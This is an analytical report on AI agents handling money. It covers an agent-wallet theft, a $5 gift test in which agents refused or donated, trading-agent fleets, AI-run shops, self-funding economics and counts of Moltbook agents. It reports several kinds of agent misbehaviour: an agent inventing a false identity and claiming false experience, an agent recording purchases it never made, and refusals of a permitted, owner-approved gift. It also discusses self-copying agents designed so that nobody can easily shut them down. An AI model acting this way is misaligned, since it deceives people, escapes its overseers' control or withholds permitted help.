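Attackers may also be able to steal an agent's money without having to persuade it. In the AIxbt theft of 2025, according to HodlFM, someone got into the agent's control dashboard and told it to transfer $106,200 in ether. Even an agent that ignored every stranger would have been exposed, because the request came through the operator's own controls. A spending limit in the wallet could have reduced the loss if the attacker could not change it from the same dashboard.

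### Eleven agents and a $5 gift

Lobstar Wilde gave money away freely, but many agents refuse to use it. In *AI Agents Decline Free Beer but Have a Big Heart*, Cesarano, Andersson and colleagues offered eleven agents a prepaid card with $5 on it. The prompt described the card as a thank-you gift and asked each agent to spend the money however it liked. The paper, from the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, was written for SIGBOVIK, a humorous computer science conference, but the researchers used real money and printed many of the replies.

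Seven agents refused, one stalled, and three chose to give the money to charity. The donations went to the Wikimedia Foundation, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for digital rights, and Doctors Without Borders. The researchers had to complete the Wikimedia payment themselves, which took fifteen minutes of a postdoc's time, worth about $10. The agent that chose the EFF filled in the form but asked for confirmation before submitting it.

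A refusal can have several causes, and most of them have nothing to do with whether an agent wants money:

- MiniMax 2.5 reasoned that the card was stolen and that the user was trying to involve it in fraud. A message containing a named person's card number and security code does look suspicious.
- Claude's browser extension cited a fixed rule against entering card details on websites, even with the owner's permission.
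- Grok 4.1 was running in a programming tool and offered to help with software instead.
- Claude Opus 4.6 found the draft paper in the folder it was working in and guessed that it was part of an experiment.

Several Claude agents also said they had no personal desires to spend the money on. Companies train their models to talk about themselves in particular ways, so these statements are weak evidence of how an agent would act if given money and a goal.

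The scaffold seems to make a large difference to whether an agent spends money. In December 2025, for *Project Deal*, Anthropic gave each participating employee's Claude agent $100 to trade for people's belongings. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, or about $22 each. They had been set up to trade, and the people involved had agreed to it. In the $5 test, by contrast, agents built for other jobs received an unexpected message asking them to use somebody's card. Cesarano and colleagues draw a similar contrast with an office shop that Claude ran for Anthropic, and argue that the ability to spend depends more on who deploys a model than on the model itself.

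The test is too small to estimate a refusal rate. Seven refusals out of eleven would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 31% to 89%, even if the agents were a random sample. They were not, since eight of them ran on models from Anthropic or OpenAI. Each set-up was also tried only once.

The researchers also conclude that memory influenced the choice of charity. The ChatGPT agent that picked the EFF had access to a security researcher's profile and mentioned his field, while the same agent without the profile picked Doctors Without Borders. The agent's explanation makes this conclusion plausible, but each setup was run only once, so the difference could be chance.

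### Who owns the money, and who bears the loss

Since an AI system cannot own property, the money in "its" wallet belongs to somebody else. Pash supplied Lobstar Wilde's $50,000 and never suggested that he had given up ownership. It is less clear who owned the gifted LOBSTAR, because strangers sent it to an agent with no legal standing, but Pash controlled the wallet and is the most likely owner. Truth Terminal's operator dealt with the same uncertainty by setting up a foundation, the Truth Collective. In the $5 test, the prompt described the card to each agent as "just for you", but it was in the name of Aman Sharma, one of the researchers, so he appeared to the charities as the donor.

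It is also unsettled whether treasure David could keep the tokens. Many legal systems let people reclaim money they paid by mistake. To do that, Pash would have had to identify him and show that the payment was a mistake, even though the agent had meant to give him something. Pash does not mention trying to get the tokens back.

Pash's loss was much smaller than the $450,000 in his title. He had not paid for most of the tokens, and the recipient's sale suggests that he could have sold them for only about $40,000. Other LOBSTAR holders, who had no control over the agent, also lost money if they sold while the price was down.

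If an agent loses money, its operator will probably recover little of it from the company that supplied the model. Hua and colleagues report that OpenAI's 2025 business terms and Anthropic's 2025 commercial terms cap each company's liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. Under that cap, an operator who paid $200 a month could claim at most $2,400.

Hua and colleagues propose that companies offering agents lock up a deposit to back specific promises, such as never paying anyone outside an approved list. A customer who spots a violation would file a claim and put down a bond, which the company would keep if the claim failed. The company would have three days to produce the agent's records, and would lose automatically if they were missing or altered. Customers would collect even if they had tricked the agent into breaking the promise, because the promise is supposed to hold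 whatever a user writes.

The payout is a fixed sum that the company chooses in advance, so it could be far below the loss. The scheme also assumes that one party provides the agent and another uses it. Pash did both, so he would have been insuring himself. The LOBSTAR holders could not have claimed, because only someone registered for a session with the agent can claim.

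## Whether agents can earn enough to pay for themselves

Truth Terminal and Lobstar Wilde both received far more money than their computing probably cost, but strangers gave them most of it. Agents have tried to earn enough to cover their running costs by trading, running shops and looking for odd jobs online. Most lost money or earned nothing, and the most successful, a vending business in Anthropic's offices, relied on people for much of the work.

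### Working out the balance

An agent's self-funding balance for an hour is

*B* = *I* − *C* − *F* − *L*,

where *I* is what it earns by selling or investing, *C* is computing, *F* is fees for payments, trades and platforms, and *L* is losses from mistakes, theft and bad bets. An agent funds itself if *B* averages zero or more over a period long enough to include its bad weeks.

This balance should appear with separate entries for gifts and the operator's unpaid work. An agent that depends on gifts stops running when donors lose interest. An operator who repairs the agent every morning without pay is subsidising it.

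Qu and colleagues use a simpler test, in which expected revenue must at least equal running costs. It leaves out the operator's time and would count a donation as revenue. It includes the cost of failed attempts, which can be high. Albergotti (2026), in *AI makes mistakes, too*, describes leaving a coding agent unattended during a trip to Europe. The agent got stuck reviewing the same data repeatedly, and the bill came to almost $500.

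Passing this test is part of what Qu and colleagues call self-sovereignty. They define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that can keep itself running by acquiring and allocating resources, and plan, decide and act online without ongoing human participation. Such an agent works without real-time oversight or a fixed sponsor. It can adapt its methods when conditions change, and it can move or copy itself so that no single party can easily shut it down. They acknowledge that no full example exists yet but expect one fairly soon.

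### The fundraiser's $8.27 an hour

The AI Village's 2025 fundraiser collected $1,984. Four agents ran for two hours a day over 30 days, so they raised

$1,984 / (4 × 30 × 2) = $8.27 per agent-hour.

The charities received all of this money, and nobody has subtracted any costs from it, so it isn't profit. In the balance above, the agents' income was zero and the $8.27 counts as gifts, which the agents could not have spent on computing without misleading the donors.

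The hourly rate isn't a market wage either, because nobody hired these agents. A market wage is what buyers will pay for an hour of some kind of work, and another worker offering the same work could expect to earn about as much. Most of the agents' money came from people who were already watching them, and more hours of work would not necessarily have attracted more viewers. If staff had run eight agents and the same people had given the same amounts, the rate would have fallen to $4.13. A year later, more capable agents raised $510 in a similar running time, or at most $2.13 per agent-hour.

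The $8.27 also leaves out free help from staff and visitors. If that help took an hour a day and was worth $30 an hour, it would come to $3.75 per agent-hour.

### What an hour of computing costs

Qu and colleagues cite a running cost of about $1 an hour for M2.5, a model from the Chinese company MiniMax. The figure comes from MiniMax itself and applies only to certain configurations. If the 2025 agents had cost that little to run and had been free to keep the donations, they would have had more than $7 an hour left over.

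Agents that run on the leading models usually cost more. The Village's bill was around $10,000 a month in June 2026 for at least 1,300 agent-hours, or at most about $7.70 an hour. Luna, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude, has managed a shop in San Francisco since April 2026. Its AI bill was about $20,000 over five months, according to *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), an article on the German retail news site etailment. Luna is on duty around the clock, so it cost about $5.50 an hour.

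Prices vary widely between models. In June 2026, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues had several models make the same 416 trading decisions (*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, 2026). The full set cost $8.25 with Alibaba's Qwen3.7-plus, or about 2 cents a decision, and $203.61 with Claude Fable 5, or about 49 cents a decision.

| Agent | How the cost arises | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
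| Trader on Qwen3.7-plus | One decision every five minutes | $0.24 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Supplier's figure | About $1 |
| Luna | $20,000 over five months | About $5.50 |
| Trader on Claude Fable 5 | One decision every five minutes | $5.87 |
| AI Village agent, June 2026 | $10,000 a month | Up to $7.70 |

At the Village's 2026 costs, donations at the 2025 rate would have covered an agent's computing with less than 60 cents an hour left over. Donations at the 2026 rate would have fallen short by more than $5 an hour.

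A cheap model helps only if somebody will pay for what it produces. Qu and colleagues mention a builder who reported on LinkedIn that an agent had published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or about 10 cents a post. Running an agent non-stop for a week at $1 an hour costs $168, which would leave about $32 for everything else. The builder's figure covers only one week, and a platform that noticed so many posts could cut off the income.

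Better-paid work is harder to get. On the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test built from real freelance projects, the agent Manus completed 2.5% of the work to a professional standard. The leading models have improved a great deal since. But Qu and colleagues point out that few tests measure revenue and costs together, so even a much higher score would not show that an agent could earn enough to cover its costs.

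### Two fleets of trading agents

Trading looks like a natural job for an agent. It requires no physical work or customers, some crypto exchanges don't check identity, and an agent can trade all night. Barton and colleagues at the research group DXRG ran two large fleets of trading agents in 2026.

In DX Terminal Pro, people put their own ether into 3,505 vaults, which are accounts that agents could trade with. About every five minutes, each agent chose to buy, sell or wait. In the later system, DXAP, agents traded perpetual futures, which are bets on a price that have no expiry date. Most DXAP accounts held simulated money, but the prices were real.

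| | DX Terminal Pro | DXAP |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 26 February to 18 March 2026 | From 8 June 2026, with results to 15 August |
| Agents | 3,505 | 500 to 599 in total |
| Market | 12 memecoins | About 100 perpetual futures |
| Money | 4,984 ether | Mostly simulated accounts of $10,000 |
| Model | Qwen3-235B | Mostly Qwen3.7-plus |
| Fee per trade | 2.3% | 0.045% to 0.145% |
| Result | Median vault returned 0.492 times its stake | Combined loss of $217,000 by 26 July |
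| Share in profit | 16.2% of vaults | 15% of agents active in one August week |

The median vault, a measure that counts every vault equally, therefore lost about half its money in three weeks. The average loss weighted by deposits may have been only 8%, since owners withdrew 92% of all the ether they had deposited, but that figure depends mostly on the largest accounts and may include ether that the agents hardly traded.

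Fees could explain much of the typical loss. An agent that swaps its whole balance keeps 97.7% of it, so 30 such swaps leave

0.977³⁰ ≈ 0.50

of the original stake even if no price moves. Active vaults averaged about 87 actions on the blockchain, though many presumably involved only part of the balance. On roughly $20 million of trading, fees would have come to about $460,000.

DXAP was unprofitable despite its much lower fees. Barton and colleagues calculated the $217,000 loss by applying a common fee of 0.055% to its results, and the agents would still have lost $148,000 without fees. The agents would probably have done worse in real trading, because the simulated accounts traded at the displayed price regardless of order size.

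The agents also did worse than people, making money on 41% of their completed trades, against 50% for a sample of human traders on the same exchange. Over a week, 53% of the human accounts were in profit. The researchers took the human sample from a leaderboard, which may have over-represented good traders. Still, DXRG built both fleets and had good reason to want them to succeed, so its report that neither had an edge is quite credible.

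Much of the agents' behaviour would worry an investor. On 1 March, 1,544 vaults bought the same token, FEET, within an hour. Early in the DX Terminal Pro run, 13.3% of trades involved something the agent had made up, though this fell to 6.1% after three weeks. One DXAP agent kept following a strategy its owner had deleted, and cited it three weeks later.

DXAP agents also didn't adjust their leverage when prices became more volatile. Leverage means betting with borrowed money, so at five times leverage a 1% fall in price costs 5% of the stake. The median agent used five times leverage in the calmest markets and in the wildest, which were almost six times as volatile.

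Users' settings largely determined how much risk an agent took. Each user set five sliders, including one for risk and one for how often to trade, and could add written instructions. Each step up the risk slider added about 0.425 to the agent's leverage. If a price moves far enough against a leveraged bet, the exchange closes the bet and the trader loses most of the stake. Of 205 such closures, 128 happened to agents told to follow price trends and trade as often as possible, though these agents held about 11% of positions. Trend-following agents set to trade less often had none in 411 positions.

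DXAP listed the three coins that had risen most, and agents bought the third-ranked coin 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was not on the list. The two coins were otherwise very similar, so this is good evidence that the scaffold also influenced which coins agents bought.

No setting reliably produced a profit. Barton and colleagues checked eight trading styles, six prompts and nine groups of users, and could not rule out luck for any of them. In DX Terminal Pro, 41% of the 87 owners who used only the sliders and never the chat finished in profit, against 16.2% overall. These owners may have differed from the others in things such as when they joined or which coins they favoured. The most dependable improvement was a rule that automatically closed each DXAP position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain. It added 0.39% per position, but the agents would still have lost money.

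A better model may not help much either. In the comparison of 416 decisions, the researchers found no measurable difference in quality between three leading models. The researchers used old market situations, so a live test could turn out differently. But if the result holds, an agent that switched from Qwen3.7-plus to Claude Fable 5 would pay 25 times as much for computing and trade no better.

### Project Vend

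In spring 2025 Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose what to stock, set prices and answered customers through the company's chat system. Andon Labs, an AI safety company that helped run the experiment, restocked the fridge and posed as the wholesaler.

The shop lost money, mostly because Claudius charged customers too little. It gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount although they made up nearly all its customers, agreed to drop the discount, and brought it back within days. After one employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes and sold them at a loss. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. For a while it also told people to pay into an account that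 did not exist.

The shop's failure was not unusual for the time. Andon Labs stated in its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly intervened.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) reports a marked improvement, with weeks of negative profit margin largely gone. Claudius had moved to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and the business had machines in San Francisco, New York and London.

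Much of the improvement came from new procedures. The new software showed Claudius what each item had cost, let it collect payment before placing an order, and prompted it to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Customers paid more and waited longer, but the quotes were realistic.

Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, an agent called Seymour Cash, which probably did not help. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Seymour tripled refunds, doubled store credits, and approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for each one it refused. One of its motivational messages to Claudius announced a quarterly revenue target of $15,000, with $2,649.20 earned so far, but gave the remaining amount as $12,287.25 instead of $12,350.80. On some nights, the two agents drifted into long exchanges about "eternal transcendence".

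People still delivered the goods and stacked the shelves, and they approved every purchase because Claudius could not pay suppliers itself. Claudius and Seymour were also ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, until an employee told them that US law has banned onion futures since 1958. Andon Labs bought a laser engraver to put logos on the tungsten cubes, which made it easier to sell some of them at a profit.

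The customers, Anthropic's employees, also grew tired of pressing Claudius for deals, which would have raised profits even if the agent had not improved. When Anthropic installed the shop in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, journalists who had not tired of haggling talked the agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026).

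Anthropic's figures cover the profit on goods but not the cost of the models, which could decide whether the business pays for itself. At Luna's rate of $4,000 a month, computing would cost $12,000 a quarter. Even if Claudius had reached its $15,000 target, selling at Seymour's minimum margin of 50% would have left only $7,500 after paying for the goods. The vending machines may well have cost less to run than Luna, but the shop also had free space in its customers' lunchroom.

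By June 2026, Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, was saying about the vending machine, "I don't actually think humans can do much better". *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes him but includes no financial accounts to support the claim. The machine may well have improved that much, given how quickly models have advanced, but Petersson also has a product to promote. In September his company announced a platform that lets other people hand their businesses to its agents.

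The same article describes a test in which about 25 journalists asked another Andon Labs agent, Vendo, to buy supplies for a conference. Vendo lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when it had not bought them, and ordered everything in a rush the night before.

### A shop that has to pay rent

Luna's shop, Andon Market, is Andon Labs' own project and a harder test. The company gave Luna $100,000 and asked it to open a shop and make a profit. Luna designed the logo, chose the stock, hired painters and interviewed staff. By September the shop had taken in about $20,000, and just over $60,000 of the budget remained, according to etailment.

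The shop has therefore spent a little under $60,000. Rent is $7,500 a month, according to a Bloomberg story cited in bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, or $37,500 for five months. Rent and the $20,000 for Claude total $57,500, which leaves almost nothing of that spending for stock, painters and wages. Andon Labs is almost certainly paying some of these bills separately, so the shop's real loss is probably well over $40,000.

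Luna estimated that the shop would break even at sales of about $500 a day, but it has been taking in about $130 a day. The estimate also looks too low, since rent and computing alone cost about $380 a day, and the other $120 would hardly pay one clerk.

Cheaper models would not make this business profitable, because its sales do not even cover the rent. The reporters who visited found few customers and an odd mix of goods. Luna charged $48 for a history of the atomic bomb that normally sells for $25. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate journalist who had to order a soda from Luna by telephone, and Luna thought he wanted a lollipop. SFGate puts the shop's revenue far below its AI bill, while etailment puts the two about equal.

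The shop needs people to do more than stack shelves. SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Andon Labs signed the lease, helped with permits, and employs and pays the staff. Luna forgot to schedule anyone for opening day and had to persuade an employee to come in at short notice. Andon Labs has also stepped in several times over employment law. One clerk told a reporter, "It's almost like I'm running the store", and described the AI as having a checklist.

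Luna is a kind manager and let 27 late arrivals pass without a warning. Petersson likes this, but told reporters that more ruthless models had made more money in his company's tests. An operator who wants an agent to pay for itself may therefore have reason to choose one that treats people worse.

### Earn money or run out of tokens

Claudius and Luna had an operator who would keep paying if they failed. *Asking agents to make money to survive*, a 2026 blog post from Inverted Passion, describes an experiment that removed this support, at least in what the agents were told. Each agent's instructions were to make money "by any means necessary" and pay it into a bitcoin wallet. Every $100 would buy another million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, and an agent that ran out would "DIE".

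The agents had a command line, web search, email and a wallet, but no connection to the real internet. Another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, invented every search result, web page and payment result, and kept track of what it had invented. The author does not name the model the agents ran on. One agent started with 10,000 tokens, worth $1 at the prompt's exchange rate, and another with a million.

Neither agent earned anything. The agent with 10,000 tokens kept checking its remaining budget and gave up on any job that looked too long. It also refused to cheat, and wrote near the end, "I'd rather die honest at 418 tokens than rich by breaking verification systems".

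The agent with a million tokens explored much more widely. It opened an account on a site that pays tips in bitcoin, found work transcribing text from images, and submitted five answers that could have earned it $10, but nobody approved them. That payment would have replaced only a tenth of its starting budget. When a site asked for its real identity, it made up a name, birth date, address and phone number. It also applied for a $120 spreadsheet job and claimed experience it did not have. It was still looking for work when it reached the experiment's limit of 50 turns.

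One run of each kind is too few to conclude that a larger budget made the agent less honest. Both agents also decided within a few turns that they were in a simulation, which may have made a false name seem harmless. Telling an agent in a later run that its surroundings were real only made it more suspicious.

The earnings are even harder to interpret, because GPT-5.6 Terra's outputs determined whether anybody paid. A simulator that produced more payments could have made both agents solvent even if they had behaved the same way. The experiment is better evidence of what agents try when they are told to earn a living, which may include identity fraud.

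### Sigil Wen's self-funding AI

In February 2026 the developer Sigil Wen announced on X the first AI that funds its own existence, improves itself and copies itself without human intervention. According to Cryptoast, Wen argues that AI is now limited by a lack of permission rather than a lack of intelligence, because the internet is built on the assumption that its users are human. Wen's answer was Conway Terminal, software that lets agents act online and pay for services without a person's approval. It uses x402, a payment protocol from the crypto exchange Coinbase.

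Qu and colleagues divide the path to self-sovereignty into four levels, and Wen's announcement claims all of them:

1. An agent can use tools, but a sponsor supplies its accounts and computing.
2. It earns enough to cover its costs, but still depends on a particular server or account.
3. It can set up copies of itself faster than others can take them down.
4. It can also test and install changes to its own methods and code.

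Conway Terminal could help an agent with the spending these levels require. Wallets, x402 and model suppliers that accept cryptocurrency already allow a program to buy its own computing, and Molty21 bought a server for a second agent that same month. But these tools don't provide income, so an agent with a working payment system and no customers has a balance of −*C* and will stop when its starting money runs out.

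Cryptoast's article contains no figures for what Wen's agent had earned or spent. A rising wallet balance would not prove that the agent was paying for itself, because Wen, a donor or a token speculator could have sent the money. Good evidence would be several months of accounts that identify paying customers, include every computing bill, and show how often people stepped in. Wen could publish most of this quite easily, apart from the customers' names.

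Whether an agent covers its costs matters more if it can copy itself. If an agent loses $1 an hour, it and its copy will together lose $2 an hour. If it makes a profit, the copy still has to earn back its setup cost and may compete with the original for customers. The developer may also want a share of the earnings. Qu and colleagues expect early self-copying agents to pay into a wallet shared with their developer, because developers have more reason to build agents that pay them. If all the copies depend on that wallet, the developer can stop them by emptying it.

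Vitalik Buterin, the Ethereum co-founder, objected mainly to Wen's goal. He argued that it is bad for the world to put more distance between people and AI, so that people can correct it only later. In his view, Ethereum exists to make people free, not to create something that acts as it likes while people's lives stay the same or get worse. This objection would apply however much the agent earned.

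His other objection is that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic control the models, so such an agent might not be independent at all. This applies less to an agent that runs on a model anyone can download, as the DX Terminal Pro traders did, but that agent would still have to keep earning enough to rent hardware.

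## How many agents act in public and how independently they do so

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, claimed more than 1.5 million agents within days. That was a count of registered accounts, which is only one of four things that "number of agents" can mean:

- Registered accounts are the logins that people or programs have created on a platform.
- Active agents are the accounts that did something, such as posting, during a given period.
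- Separate operators are the people or organisations running those accounts.
- Self-directed agents choose what to do without a person prompting each action or writing the text.

The number of registered accounts, the number that post, and the number run by agents acting independently can differ greatly. One operator can register thousands of accounts that never post, and a busy account may publish only what a person types.

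### Counting Moltbook's agents

Moltbook looks and works much like Reddit. Agents post in topic communities, comment and vote, while people, in theory, can only read. Creating an account took a single request to Moltbook's server, and at first the site didn't limit how many requests one person could send.

On 31 January the security company Wiz discovered that anyone could read and edit Moltbook's entire database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the 1.5 million agents belonged to about 17,000 human owners, an average of about 88 each. This average is probably misleading, since a few people running registration scripts could have created most of the accounts. The count of owners may be too high, because one person can sign up with several email addresses. It may also be too low, because *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) describes linking an agent to an operator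 as optional, so some operators may be missing from the database.

Papers that count the accounts that actually posted or commented include *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026), *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) and *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues, 2026).

| What the figure counts | Number | Period | Source |
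|---|---|---|---|
| Registered accounts | 1.5 million | To about 31 January 2026 | Wiz |
| Registered accounts | Over 2.8 million | To some point in February | *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* |
| Human owners | About 17,000 | To about 31 January | Wiz |
| Accounts that posted or commented | 6,159 | First 3.5 days | Holtz |
| Accounts that posted or commented | 55,932 | First 14 days | Li |
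| Accounts that posted or commented | 120,852 | To 9 March | Zerhoudi and colleagues |
| Accounts that posted or commented | 183,565 | To 31 July | Di Ciocco and colleagues |

Moltbook claimed 2.8 million accounts in February, but even by the end of July, the number of accounts that had ever posted or commented was less than 7% of that figure.

Most Moltbook accounts did not stay active for long. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 53,809 accounts that had posted or commented at least five times by 9 March, but only 3,918 of them (7.3%) were active in the last two days of the study. Some of the others probably came back, since two days is a short time. Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026), in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, followed the site until mid-June and found 30,076 accounts that had posted on a fairly steady schedule. They could track only 2,612 of these for four weeks or more, but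 they may have missed some activity because Moltbook restricted access to its data in February.

### Unanswered comments and copied messages

Moltbook's agents wrote a great deal but seldom held conversations. Holtz found that in the first 3.5 days, 93.5% of comments received no reply and 34.1% of all messages were exact copies of others. Seven texts accounted for 16.1% of messages, and one of them advertised a memecoin.

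The pattern continued after the first rush. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91.4% of the posts that received comments over 40 days had none from their own author. About three-quarters of the accounts that Di Ciocco and colleagues counted had never commented, compared with 59% on Reddit over an equally long period in 2008.

Moltbook's own instructions are a more likely explanation for much of this than people writing the posts, and none of it shows that people wrote them. An agent that joined through OpenClaw fetched a checklist from Moltbook's server, every 30 minutes by default, and worked through it. Zerhoudi and colleagues recovered 41 archived copies of the instruction files and compared changes in them with what agents did next. New limits on posting changed behaviour at once, but agents ignored advice such as upvoting good posts until it became a step in the checklist.

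The instructions also shaped what agents wrote. Agents often called their operators "my human", a phrase that appeared about 94 times per 1,000 messages in Holtz's data. Li traced the phrase, which looked like slang the agents had developed among themselves, to a Moltbook file suggesting that agents share something they had helped their human with that day. Moltbook's developers were therefore steering thousands of agents at once, whatever each operator had told them to do.

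### How one agent can pass for a crowd

Activity on a site can greatly overstate the number of participants. On the blogging site ClawPrint, Claude Opus from the AI Village wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. Tekofsky reports that the site had 3,366 posts, so Claude Opus wrote about 56 comments for every post.

One way to measure such concentration is the effective number of commenters,

*N* = 1 / (*p*₁² + *p*₂² + …),

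where each *p* is one commenter's share of the total. Ten equally busy commenters give *N* = 10. ClawPrint's figure is about 1.002, so someone who read its comments at random would almost always be reading Claude Opus.

Moltbook had the same problem on a larger scale. Li found that four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, or 32.4% of the total, nearly all of them on 5 February. Their shares limit the effective number of commenters, *N*, to about 34, however many other accounts commented. If one person ran all four accounts, the limit is about ten.

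Li believes that one person operated all four accounts. When two or more of them commented on the same post, the typical gap was 12 seconds, which suggests a script working through a list. However, their comments varied more than those of ordinary accounts, and Li acknowledges that this could mean there were several operators. After 5 February the four accounts were almost inactive.

### Separating scheduled posts from prompted ones

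It is much harder to count self-directed agents, because a post looks the same whether an agent or a person decided to publish it. Li's approach relies on the regular rhythm of posts that OpenClaw's heartbeat timer produces and human prompting disrupts. For each account with at least five posts, Li calculated the coefficient of variation,

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap.

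An account that posts exactly every four hours has a coefficient of variation (CoV) of zero because the time between its posts never varies. Li treated accounts with a CoV below 0.5 as leaning autonomous and those above 1 as leaning human. Of 9,838 accounts, 15.3% leaned autonomous, 54.8% leaned human, and the rest fell in between.

These percentages are less informative than they look. *Autoreflection* (2026) accepts that very regular posting is good evidence of automation, but points out that irregular posting does not prove a person was involved. An agent may post irregularly because it responds to a mention, runs out of paid tokens, or decides it has nothing to post.

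The last possibility alone could hide most unprompted agents from Li's test. Suppose an agent wakes on a perfectly regular timer and posts with probability *p* each time. The number of wake-ups between posts then varies at random, and the CoV is

√(1 − *p*).

The agent would have to post on more than 75% of its wake-ups to score below 0.5. If it posted on one in ten, it would score 0.95, near the top of the ambiguous range, although nobody had prompted it.

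Switching off a computer can have a larger effect. If an agent posts every half-hour while its operator's laptop is on, from nine to five, it has sixteen half-hour gaps and one sixteen-hour gap each day. The CoV of those gaps is about 2.6, which Li would class as very irregular.

Real accounts run by software can also have irregular gaps between actions. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the 100 busiest accounts still active in March and found irregular gaps in 99 of them. They counted comments as well as posts, whereas Li used only posts. The accounts' typical gaps were under four minutes, and one account had performed 58,995 actions, so software was clearly running them. But software that sends thousands of messages may be a simple spam script that doesn't use a model to choose its actions.

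The test can also err in the other direction, by scoring an account as autonomous when a person writes its posts and schedules them at regular intervals. The true share of self-directed agents could therefore be higher or lower than 15.3%.

Li tried to confirm the method using a 44-hour shutdown after the security breach, when Moltbook cancelled every agent's login token. Irregular accounts made up 87.7% of those posting in the first six hours after it reopened, which Li attributes to operators logging their agents back in. But Li also explains a surge of regular accounts over the next three days by saying that they needed no manual reconfiguration and returned before human operators. These explanations contradict each other, so the shutdown does little to support the method.

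The paper's best-known conclusion is that people were behind Moltbook's viral content, including its lobster religion and its manifestos against humanity. Li traced six such themes to the first accounts that posted them and found that none was clearly autonomous. But Li could classify only four of the six accounts by the timing of their posts, three as irregular and one as mixed. If 15.3% of accounts are autonomous, four accounts picked at random would include no autonomous ones about half the time, since 0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51. Li also cites Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who found that several famous screenshots traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist. Stewart's findings are stronger evidence, but they cover only those screenshots.

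### How much the operators do

Even an agent that nobody prompts follows choices that a person made earlier. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes the text files that Moltbook operators write to set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, and compares the result to a programmable persona. Some operators specify these in detail, while others leave much of this to the agent.

Lai and colleagues interviewed 11 operators and surveyed 53. Of those surveyed, 50 had changed their agent's setup, and about two-thirds made changes at least weekly. Their agents were still active and wrote unusually distinctive posts, so these operators were probably more attentive than most.

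The people interviewed treated their agents very differently. One operator did not much care what his agent wrote as long as it earned karma, Moltbook's points for popular posts. Another wanted to learn what his would do "when I'm not involved". A third had set his agent to discuss food prices, but broadened its subject to finance after noticing that it kept responding to the same things.

That third operator was correcting a common problem. Of the 2,612 agents with at least four weeks of data, 65% wrote about a narrower range of topics over time. The agents that stayed varied tended to have operators who valued originality and gave them varied material. Lai and colleagues did not assign these practices, so the operators may not have caused the difference.

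Scheduled agents also need maintenance. For *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), researchers ran their own agents on Moltbook every 20 minutes for a week. Each agent completed about 400 sessions, but the researchers had to restart some by hand when the server ran short of resources or the agents hit usage limits.

None of these studies can measure how often people write posts themselves, because Moltbook does not record it. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) observed 175,036 accounts but could not determine which agents were fully autonomous, which took directions from people and which were operated directly by people.

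### Moltbook under Meta

Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026 and hired its founders, Matt Schlicht and Ben Parr, as Fortune (2026) reported. The Hans India's *Meta Acquires AI-Only Social Platform Moltbook to Boost Agentic AI Ambitions* adds that existing users could keep using the site for now.

A fairly fixed set of accounts seems to be writing most of the new material on Moltbook. The site reported about 2.4 million posts in the spring, and Di Ciocco and colleagues had collected almost 3.3 million by the end of July, a rise of more than a third. The number of accounts that researchers had seen posting or commenting rose by only about 5%, from 175,036 to 183,565, and some of that rise may come from differences in how the two teams gathered data.

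Meta was interested in Moltbook partly for its registry, which an executive described as verifying agents and tying them to human owners. A reliable registry would make it much easier to count operators, but it would not show whether an owner had written a particular post.

### What payment records show

Researchers can also count agents through blockchain transactions, which anyone can inspect. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses data from August 2026 to measure how much agents register, sell and buy. "Web4" is the paper's term for an internet where AI agents take part in the economy on their own behalf.

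Researchers counted 386,665 identities across 26 networks under EIP-8004, a standard for listing agents on a blockchain. Registration was again a poor guide to activity. The BNB Smart Chain network had 61.6% of the identities but only 2.2% of the feedback records that rate agents' services, while the Base network had 10.5% of the identities and 79.5% of the feedback.

Jin and colleagues then measured payments through x402, the payment protocol that Sigil Wen's software uses. They collected transactions from 105 addresses belonging to known x402 payment processors on Base. They counted a payment only if the ledger also showed a transfer of USDC, a dollar-linked token, with the same payer, recipient and amount.

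They found 11.64 million payments over 30 days, worth $639,049 in total, or about 5.5 cents each. There were 16,892 buyers and 84,314 sellers, so the average seller received $7.58 that month. At the $1 an hour quoted for MiniMax's M2.5 model, that would pay for less than eight hours of computing. Some sellers may have earned far more than the average, but most cannot have supported themselves on these payments.

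Buyers and sellers in this data are addresses. One person or program can create any number of addresses, and an ordinary script with no language model can pay through x402. The number of active agents is therefore uncertain, and the data don't show how many separate operators there are.

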